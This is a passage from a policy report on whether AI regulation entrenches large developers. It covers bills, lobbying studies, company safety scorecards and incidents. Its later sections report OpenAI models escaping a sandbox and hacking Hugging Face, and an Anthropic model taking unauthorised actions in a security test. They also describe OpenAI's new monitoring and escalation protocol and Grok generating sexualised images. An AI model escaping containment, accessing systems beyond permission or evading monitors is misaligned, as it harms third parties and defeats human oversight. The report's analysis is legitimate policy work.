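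The bill might instead harm the leading AI companies most. The early summary by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill itself refers to systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. It also restricts models with what it calls precursor characteristics, such as deceiving humans or helping someone design a biological weapon. If officials decided that today's best models already met one of these descriptions, the leading companies could lose their main products. The department could order a dangerous system modified or shut down, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A company that broke the law could lose its authorisation to operate, so it is hard to argue that the bill favours the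 industry as a whole.

The length of the pause matters too, and the bill sets no end date. Every developer would save the money it had planned to spend on large training runs. The leader would also keep earning $60 billion a year, which it could spend on chips and data centres to use when the pause ended. The challenger earns $20 million a year and might not find investors willing to wait. A short pause that capped training at the current frontier could therefore narrow the gap between them, while a long pause with a lower cap would probably widen it.

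Developers abroad could continue unless their own governments also imposed a pause. The bill directs the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, but neither would take effect immediately. Until then, the pause could preserve the current ranking among American companies while foreign competitors gained on them.

### What the rules mean for open-weight developers

The American frontier laws contain no general exemption for open-weight models. In both the Illinois text and the FRONTIER Act, deploying a model includes making it available to others for modification or copying. The federal bill also lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification. A company that has sold access to a model for a year and then decides to publish the weights would have to reassess the risks and publish a new report. This is a modest burden for a small developer,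 and it is justified because publishing the weights means losing control over users.

Compulsory testing would be a heavier burden. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, counts open-source release as deployment, so its testing rules would cover developers of open-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. An approval rule based on the worst that anyone could do with a model would be stricter still for these developers. A closed model could pass with the help of filters, but people who download an open model's weights can leave the filters out. The rule could therefore favour closed models even if the same standard applied to everyone, as in Salop and Scheffman's case of a rule that removes the cheap substitute.

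Once a model's weights have been released, the government can do little. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover models derived from the suspended one, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. Foreign releases are even harder to control. Crowell & Moring note that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. But a fine would do little to deter a lab with no American assets.

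The invented foreign lab falls outside the American frontier rules because training its model took only half the threshold number of operations. As training becomes more efficient, models below the threshold will be able to do more of what frontier models do now. A high threshold is a good answer to the claim that the rules entrench large firms, but it also exempts many of the models that a criminal could download and run without supervision. Lowering it would cover more of these models but also burden more small developers.

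## Lobbying records and interviews: what large AI firms ask for

If restrictions entrench the leading AI developers, those developers should be asking for them. Testing this requires predicting which rules they would want, because a company can praise "regulation" in public without giving anything up. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a leading firm gains only from a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself. OpenAI and Anthropic should therefore want licences, limits on free substitutes and requirements they already meet. They should resist lawsuits and any rule that slows only the most advanced models.

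### What policy experts worried about

Most lobbying happens in private, so *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with people who watch it closely. The interviewees were current and former congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and foundations, mostly in the United States. The researchers held the interviews in January and February 2024 and did not invite anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Interviewees looked at a table of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most for AI.

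Experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and withholding or selectively releasing information in 9. Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and remedies lawmakers consider. For example, companies warn that rules would mean losing an arms race with China, or publish voluntary safety policies that later become the template for a law.

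Most interviewees feared that industry would obtain weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One argued that AI developers had not yet managed to commercialise their products, which is no longer true. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026. The other argued that regulatory barriers hardly matter next to "billion-dollar training runs", which is true of disclosure duties but not of licences.

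A former congressional staffer gave the clearest account of how entrenchment could work. A large company gets its existing practices written into law, so it spends nothing more while its competitors have to catch up.

The interviews also complicate the usual defence of AI laws, which is that they exempt small firms. Experts listed exemptions for particular companies, and higher computing thresholds in the EU AI Act, among the ways industry weakens a law. Two cited the French start-up Mistral. Cédric O, a former senior French official with a stake in the company, had lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. An exemption can protect newcomers and also favour a well-connected one, much as the oil quotas Stigler described benefited small refiners.

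Seventeen interviews can't establish how often companies use these methods or whether they work. The sample wasn't random, and the table may have prompted people to name methods they would not have thought of on their own. Most interviewees did not believe the industry had captured American AI policy.

### A count of news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to hyping a technology, and searched for them in 100 news articles. Two researchers read each article separately, then settled disagreements by discussion. They found 249 instances. Apart from attempts to influence public debate, the most common involved companies disregarding existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, or interpreting them contentiously.

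Forty-nine of the articles included an argument justifying the industry's position. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

The choice of articles strongly affected these numbers. The researchers took 25 from their own collection of articles about regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025. Lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 but only 2 of the 75. The Reuters figure is weak evidence of how often technology companies lobby, because reporters can write about a lawsuit or an announcement the same day but seldom learn of a private meeting.

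The coding also took a lot of judgement. Before they conferred, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues say they do not estimate how much capture occurs or establish what causes it. They also define capture broadly, counting violations of copyright law even where nobody has changed the law. None of the 27 categories is specifically for companies seeking strict rules to burden their rivals, so the readers would have recorded such a request simply as lobbying.

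Both studies are moderate evidence against the prediction, because experts and reporters mostly saw companies trying to weaken rules. But the evidence ends in early 2025, before the leading developers made their most detailed requests.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic treated actual laws

Sam Altman's May 2023 call for licensing fits the prediction well, since licensing is the rule most likely to keep rivals out. But TIME reported the next month that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials against treating general-purpose models like its own as high-risk under the AI Act, which is hard to square with the prediction. Wei and colleagues cite TIME's report as evidence that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

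In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill was stricter than its successor, SB 53. Amodei wrote on X in August 2026 that Anthropic had been "ambivalent" about SB 1047 and had objected to its low size threshold. A company trying to burden small rivals would have wanted a low threshold, though Amodei was describing his own company's position two years later.

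The two companies also split over SB 53, which Anthropic supported in 2025 and OpenAI lobbied against. In a letter to Newsom that year, OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. It also used the entrenchment claim to ask for fewer rules, arguing that large firms can absorb compliance costs, whereas "early-stage teams often cannot". That argument hardly applies to the law Newsom signed, whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

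A year later, OpenAI asked California to make the same law stricter, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In July 2026, two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity, and monitoring for such incidents while a model is still in training or testing. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that these duties could become a "moat" around established companies if they eventually applied to smaller ones.

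For now, the duties would apply to OpenAI's largest competitors. OpenAI had already strengthened its own safeguards, at "great cost and delays to frontier research", so a legal requirement would require little more of it but could require a lot of a large rival. This closely resembles the tactic the former congressional staffer described and is some of the best evidence for the prediction. But start-ups would remain exempt, and the biggest companies would have to monitor their models more closely, which seems reasonable after the Hugging Face attack.

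In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Congress for mandatory national rules that would apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and exempt start-ups (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lehane also endorsed four California bills, on topics such as independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, and acknowledged that OpenAI had not backed some of them before. The essay lists SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported" but does not mention the lobbying against it.

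OpenAI has moved away from licensing. Its June 2026 proposal would require federal testing before a model's release but would not let regulators decide whether a company may deploy the model, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). The proposal would also turn recent state laws into a federal standard, as the Institute for Security and Technology explains in its annotated copy. OpenAI already has to prepare for those laws, so the federal version would add little to its costs.

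Anthropic wants the government to be able to block both the release of a model and its training or internal use, according to a hostile summary of the legislative principles Amodei published in November, in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Such a veto can keep a rival out of the market, which a test report can't do, so Anthropic's request deserves closer scrutiny on competition grounds than OpenAI's.

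### Lobbyists and election money

The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. That year, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry. These figures are evidence of access but not of what the lobbyists asked for. A congressional staffer told the researchers that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Large companies may have the most influence in those associations, so a company can endorse a bill while its association opposes it.

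The purpose of election spending is easier to identify. According to Birhane and colleagues, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have backed super PACs, campaign funds that can raise unlimited sums, to promote "industry-friendly policies". They cite a New York Times headline for the figure of $200 million in pledges to such funds. Meta launched two more at state level in February 2026, according to Transformer. On the other side, Anthropic launched a $20 million super PAC the same month, according to the news summary TBPN Digest.

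Pledges are different from spending, but a ratio of ten to one suggests that most of the industry's political money opposes strict rules. Andreessen Horowitz's position is consistent with the entrenchment claim, since it invests in young companies that such rules might burden. Meta's position is harder to reconcile with the claim, because Meta is among the largest AI developers and could easily pay for audits, yet it is spending heavily to elect opponents of regulation.

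### The dispute between Sacks and Amodei

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025. The quarrel apparently began with Anthropic's support for SB 53, according to The Decoder. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

The argument resumed in August 2026 on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said that, according to several trusted people, Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, describes the more serious argument from Sacks, who believes that Anthropic is using fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily meet. He compared an AI agency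 to the DMV, the American office that licenses drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval.

Amodei replied that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. SB 53 exempts smaller companies, the testing Anthropic favours is stricter for frontier models, and the pacing it prefers would slow only the best models while others caught up. Amodei also argued that AI concentrates power under any rules because of the computing it needs, and that fair institutions can protect weaker parties much as courts do.

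Amodei's reply is mostly accurate about the state laws, but they don't "completely exempt" smaller companies, because a small frontier developer still has to file short reports. Congress may also set a much lower revenue threshold, as the FRONTIER Act would for annual audits. His defence therefore depends on the thresholds in the final text of each bill.

Kahn sided mainly with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food-safety rules that large chains find easier to meet. The comparison is weak because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and an industry with a handful of firms could lose most of its competition if a rule drove out two.

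In September, after Amodei called for slower development and Altman agreed, Sacks told them to "go ahead". In a post that Townhall (2026) quotes, he argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. He said they already had a good commercial reason to do so, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to huge lawsuits. Sacks accused them of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability, and said that making a slowdown conditional on regulation would look like blackmail.

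Both companies have slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Sacks is right that they didn't need a law for that. A year-long slowdown would be harder, because either company would lose ground to the other if it stopped alone, and an agreement between them could violate antitrust law. In his September essay, quoted by The American Conservative, Amodei gave another reason for regulation: it also covers companies that are "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

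The charge about liability is the one most worth checking in a bill's text. Lawsuits can cost the leading developers far more than audits, so they would have a strong selfish reason to want government approval if it shielded them from being sued. Disclosure duties that leave victims free to sue don't give developers that protection.

Sacks's own predictions have also shifted emphasis to abuse by politicians. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that after the Democrats won the November midterm elections, he forecast a federal AI department that would demand changes to models before release and use this power to censor speech. If he is right, Anthropic would be one of the companies subject to those demands.

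People on both sides of this dispute have money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public when they called for regulation; The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted this about OpenAI's September appeal. A reputation for safety might reassure investors, and so might rules that limit competition. Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, which invests in AI start-ups. The firm says it and Sacks have sold large parts of their AI holdings, but in 2025 it drew questions about a conflict of interest when it funded Vultron, a start-up that sells AI tools to federal contractors. Vultron's press release mentioned Sacks's White House role, according to Gizmodo.

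### Whether the evaluators are independent

When rules rely on outside testing, it matters who the testers are. Sacks and other critics focus on METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The American Conservative reports that METR is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker co-founded by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. Hot Air goes further and describes the whole network of safety institutions as directly controlled by Anthropic and its circle.

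METR's ties to AI companies are close enough to matter, but they are not evidence of control. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. According to its donation page, it doesn't accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, but that rule doesn't cover a grant from an organisation that an employee helped to found. METR also gets free access to models from the companies it examines, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a company that disliked a report could restrict that access and make the next report harder to write.

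METR has criticised Anthropic in public. Its May 2026 review of one of the company's risk reports found that a staff survey cited in the report gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" (METR, 2026). An organisation under Anthropic's control would be unlikely to publish that. The more serious concern is METR's future independence. A laboratory that depends on a drug company's money may find it harder to report that a drug doesn't work, even if its scientists are honest and the current drugs are good.

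Criticism of Anthropic also doesn't show whether METR would be fair to Anthropic's rivals. A better test would be to have METR and an evaluator without such ties assess the same models from several companies, and compare their conclusions. Bias matters more if the government uses the evaluator's report to block models, because a biased evaluator can then keep a rival out of the market rather than just embarrass it with a published report.

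Governments could reduce the problem by choosing the evaluators themselves and paying them from a levy on all large developers. Wei and colleagues also recommend independent funding for the field. Some personal ties would remain, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of them have worked together. Sacks's objection is a good reason for strict conflict-of-interest rules, but it only weakly supports letting the companies test themselves.

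### The July 2026 letter on open-weight models

Free open-weight models limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, so one would expect both companies to want them restricted. The issue became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A White House official said there was evidence that Moonshot had improperly used American models for distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

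By PPC Land's count, 77 organisations signed a letter on July 24 defending open-weight models. The signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, also signed, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI and Google keep their leading models closed, so their signatures are evidence against the prediction, though fairly weak evidence because signing a letter commits a company to little. Other signers, such as Nvidia, whose chips run open models, had an obvious interest in defending them.

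Anthropic did not sign the letter. Shepard and Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Sacks accused the company of lobbying to hamstring Chinese competitors. Three days after the letter, Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban. Amodei wrote that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Amodei agreed with the signers that open models strengthen competition, but disputed their claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

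This reply is good evidence against the simplest version of the capture charge, because Amodei rejected the measure that would have protected Anthropic most directly. But he supported keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Each of these measures has a security rationale and would also help Anthropic commercially.

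The first two measures would slow Chinese rivals. The tests would apply equally to open and closed models, but only closed ones could rely on filters and account bans to pass. Exempting less capable models would protect most start-ups and academics, but not a developer like Moonshot, whose model competes directly with Anthropic's. Holding back such developers is the purpose of testing if open models near the frontier really are more dangerous, but it entrenches large firms if the tests exaggerate the danger. The quality of the tests therefore matters more than Amodei's reasons for wanting them.

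### Why motive does not settle effect

A rule can benefit the public even if a company asks for it out of self-interest. OpenAI may want a monitoring duty because its competitors would have to spend money on it, but the public would still benefit if the monitoring caught a model breaking into someone else's computers.

Sincere people can also produce a bad rule. A queue for government approval would delay Anthropic's rivals even if Amodei cared only about safety. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulatory capture need not involve corruption. Lawmakers who know little about a fast-moving technology turn to those who understand it, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that in AI these are mostly the dominant companies. Regulators can then adopt a large company's view of what is practical without anyone planning it.

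Companies' support for a rule is also hard to interpret because they compare the rule with what they expect to happen without it. Suppose audits would cost a developer $50 million a year, and it sees a 20% chance of a forced pause that would cost it $5 billion. If endorsing audits lowers that chance to 15%, the endorsement reduces the developer's expected costs from a pause by $250 million, even though it would rather have no rules. Fear of a forced pause was realistic in 2026. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, campaigned for an agency that could inspect labs, block releases and order a shutdown.

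Companies can also misjudge what their campaigns will achieve. In 2026, words about risk and regulation made up about eight times as large a share of Anthropic's published text as of OpenAI's, according to a Financial Times analysis in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it had to cut off everyone. Critics said the company's own warnings had helped bring about the ban.

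## Audits and case histories of company safety measures

What a company did after supporting a rule is partly on record, though its reasons for supporting the rule are often unclear. Researchers have scored companies on their promises and safety plans, and several lawsuits and scandals led to product changes with known dates. Evidence that harm fell is much scarcer, mainly because companies hold most of the relevant data and publish little of it.

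### Promises to the White House

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, for example, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased weights from theft and support research on risks to society. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole group settled the rest.

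The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. All of them had reported what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. Only Google and Inflection had published evidence of giving their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero means the company had published no evidence, which most of the commitments didn't require. Some of the eleven companies hardly develop models of their own, and others may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private. High scores can mislead too. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but half of the companies made no models that generate audio or images and mostly got the points automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when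 a company's other actions contradicted them, as with the point Meta got for protecting children.

The study has no baseline, so it can't show whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report within about six months what they did, and especially what they did differently.

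The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Money is probably not the main explanation for the gap, since Apple, Nvidia and IBM could easily have afforded the paperwork and scored 13%, 50% and 53%.

### What the scorecards reward

Three more recent scorecards differ in what they grade. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades what companies disclose about their main models, including training data and economic effects. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risk against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up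 to June 3, 2026.

| Scorecard | What earns a good score | Companies | Typical score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence of keeping the 2023 promises | 16 | 53% (mean) | 83%, OpenAI |
| Transparency Index | Disclosure about the main model | 13 | 40 out of 100 (mean) | 95, IBM |
| Stelling and colleagues | Specific commitments in the safety framework | 12 | 18% (median) | 34%, Anthropic |
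| AI Safety Index | Expert judgement of safety practices | 9 | 1.27 out of 4.3, or D (mean) | 2.66, or C+, Anthropic |

The average transparency score had been 58 a year earlier. The 2025 edition changed some of the questions, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. Even so, Meta's score fell a long way, from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI. IBM ranked first, but transparency is not the same as safety, and IBM doesn't build the models that worry people most.

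Stelling's group found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it nearly impossible to say later that the company broke its word. The low scores are only partly due to the immaturity of the field. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median. On governance problems that other industries solved long ago, such as naming an executive responsible for risk, it would score 75% against a median of 20%.

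The AI Safety Index comes closest to assessing conduct, but its grades also depend most on who is judging. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, campaigns for stricter AI rules, and its panel includes Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who have both warned for years that AI could escape human control. No company got better than a D+ for existential safety, which is unsurprising given those views. The grades for current harms should depend less on such views, and they range from a B- for Anthropic to an F for xAI and Mistral.

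None of the four scorecards counts frauds, injuries or stolen models. A company could move from 18% to 54% on Stelling's scale by rewriting a document, and nobody knows how much harm that would prevent. Burnat and Davidson's model of proxy compliance implies it would prevent some harm, because specific promises leave evidence a regulator can use.

### Safety frameworks under California's law

Since January 2026, SB 53 has made large developers legally accountable for their safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks to see how the promises have changed.

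In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. Counting each of those as an improvement lowers the share of changes for the worse to about 48%, though a new commitment may matter less than the one it accompanies.

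The companies' explanations often didn't make these changes clear. In 64% of cases, the company's own account didn't identify both the particular commitment that had changed and the direction of the change. In 30% of cases, the account didn't mention that type of commitment at all. Companies failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version refers only to "historical rates", while the announcement said that DeepMind had "sharpened" its capability levels.

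The share of unidentified changes was 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell from 78% to 72%. Eight revisions are too few to show any effect of the law. The coding also has limited independence, because Claude models did the first pass and all the reliability checks, Zhu was the only human coder, and some of the documents came from Claude's developer, Anthropic. The models often disagreed over whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 64% is less reliable than the 30%.

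SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification when it changes its framework. Zhu proposes also requiring a list of every changed commitment, which would take very little work. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of most of its revisions, but it didn't publish one for its largest revision. Of the 86 changes in that revision, 58 were hard or impossible to identify from Anthropic's account of it.

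Enforcing the promises is harder than tracking them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading of the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Such wording can help a company defend itself when breaking a clear promise could lead to a fine.

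California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report its models' July attack on Hugging Face. The state requires reports only of incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI disclosed its role days after Hugging Face announced the breach. Mission Local reported that the law also didn't cover several cases of unauthorised access by Anthropic and Meta models that were disclosed later.

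### Lawsuits over chatbots and young users

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. About a week later the company announced parental controls, which it released at the end of September. It also began building a system that estimates users' ages from how they use the product. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, faced similar lawsuits from 2024 onwards. In November 2025 it stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations, which were part of its main product.

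By August 2026, OpenAI had a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to Kahn, it restricts romantic or overly human-like conversation, has extra safeguards around self-harm, eating disorders and explicit material, and reminds users more often to take breaks. Users get this version automatically if they give an age of 13 to 17 or if the age-prediction system classifies them as under 18.

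Besides the lawsuits, OpenAI faced pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who warned its board in September 2025 that the recent deaths were "unacceptable" (MLex, *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs*, 2025). Both were reviewing OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, so they could have obstructed a plan worth far more to it than any likely damages award. The sequence of events is good evidence that some kind of legal pressure changed the product, but weak evidence that liability alone would have.

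In October 2025, OpenAI tested an updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It found that 91% of the answers met its standards, up from 77% for the previous version, which cut unsatisfactory answers by about three fifths. But OpenAI wrote both the test and the standards, and better answers in a test don't establish that fewer people came to harm. The company also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so even a small change in how well ChatGPT responds to them could matter a great deal.

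Outside researchers would need a comparison group to estimate the effect. OpenAI could have introduced the teen version in some places a few months before others, then let researchers compare emergency visits for self-harm. Deaths are too rare for any single company's data to settle the question quickly. Parental controls are also hard to evaluate because the parents who switch them on are probably more attentive than average, and their children would have been safer anyway.

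Age prediction also mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. Suppose that 10 million of a service's 100 million users are under 18, and that the system recognises 90% of them but misjudges 5% of adults. It would restrict 9 million minors and 4.5 million adults, and miss 1 million minors. A third of restricted users would be adults. These rates are invented, but even a fairly accurate system will restrict many adults when most users are adults.

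These cases suit liability unusually well. The families knew which product was involved and had records of the conversations, so they could at least try to connect the harm to a company. A pensioner who loses money to a cloned-voice scam usually can't tell which model made the voice. The success of lawsuits in changing chatbots for teenagers is therefore weak evidence that similar suits would curb deliberate fraud.

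### Restrictions after the Grok scandal

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs that others had posted, and Grok posted the results as public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

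On January 9, 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images in Grok's replies. This restricted who could make the images more than what the images could show. In mid-January, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and regulators in several countries began investigating, X said it would stop all users from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

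Reuters reporters tested Grok's new restrictions using pictures of themselves and one another. Grok's public account had largely stopped producing sexualised images, but the separate chatbot still produced them in most of the reporters' attempts, even when they said the person pictured had not consented. The restrictions had therefore reduced public abuse much more than private abuse.

That is close to a clear example of proxy compliance, but the public restriction was still worth having because much of the harm to victims came from the images appearing under their own posts, where friends and strangers would see them. Only xAI could supply the counts of private images before and after the change that are needed to measure the total reduction. Half a year later, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

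### OpenAI's two-week pause

The Hugging Face incident led to much more expensive measures. OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August.

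eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* noted that this was narrower than the word "pause" implies. Other training and research continued. The company also had more than one reason to act, because it had found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own framework. OpenAI told reporters that the measures were part of a broader tightening of standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Meanwhile, state attorneys general were demanding information and asserting that it might have broken the law, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* shows. The pause can't be credited to public distrust alone.

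The new monitoring is probably more important than the two weeks. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the internal uses it considered riskiest but not every training run in which models used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as one called Sol uses tools. Simple detectors check every step and pass suspicious activity to more powerful systems. If these find a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm; otherwise, they are expected to stop the work.

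OpenAI puts the cost of monitoring at about 20% of the computing power being monitored, so monitoring $500 million of work would cost another $100 million. A company wouldn't spend that much just for appearances if something cheaper would suffice. Unlike the cost of an audit, the cost of monitoring grows roughly in proportion to use, so a rule requiring it would burden small developers less than a fixed cost with the same total, though they would still have to build or buy the system.

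The announcement includes the cost but omits what share of known breaches the system caught in tests, how often it raised false alarms, and how many times staff stopped a run. OpenAI could publish these figures for simulated attacks without revealing much to a real attacker. Without them, an outsider can be fairly confident that OpenAI made a serious effort, but much less confident that the effort would stop the next incident.

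### Anthropic's pauses and its weaker promises

Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July, in one of which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. The company cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before the incidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

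In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, by at least six weeks, to January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. The company also stopped general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Both steps risk losing customers to OpenAI and Google, so they are hard to dismiss as publicity, although a company about to sell shares also gains from looking responsible.

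The delay's effect on safety is uncertain. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller experiments continue during the delay. But the forecast covers only timing, and a delay could also reduce risk by leaving the next model better protected against theft or better monitored. No one could judge that until Anthropic showed what it had fixed by January.

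The AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped written pledges to stop on their own if a model came close to a danger limit, sometimes by making a pause depend on what competitors did. Two of these companies made the pauses described above even after changing their pledges. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists Anthropic's change among the main criticisms of the company.

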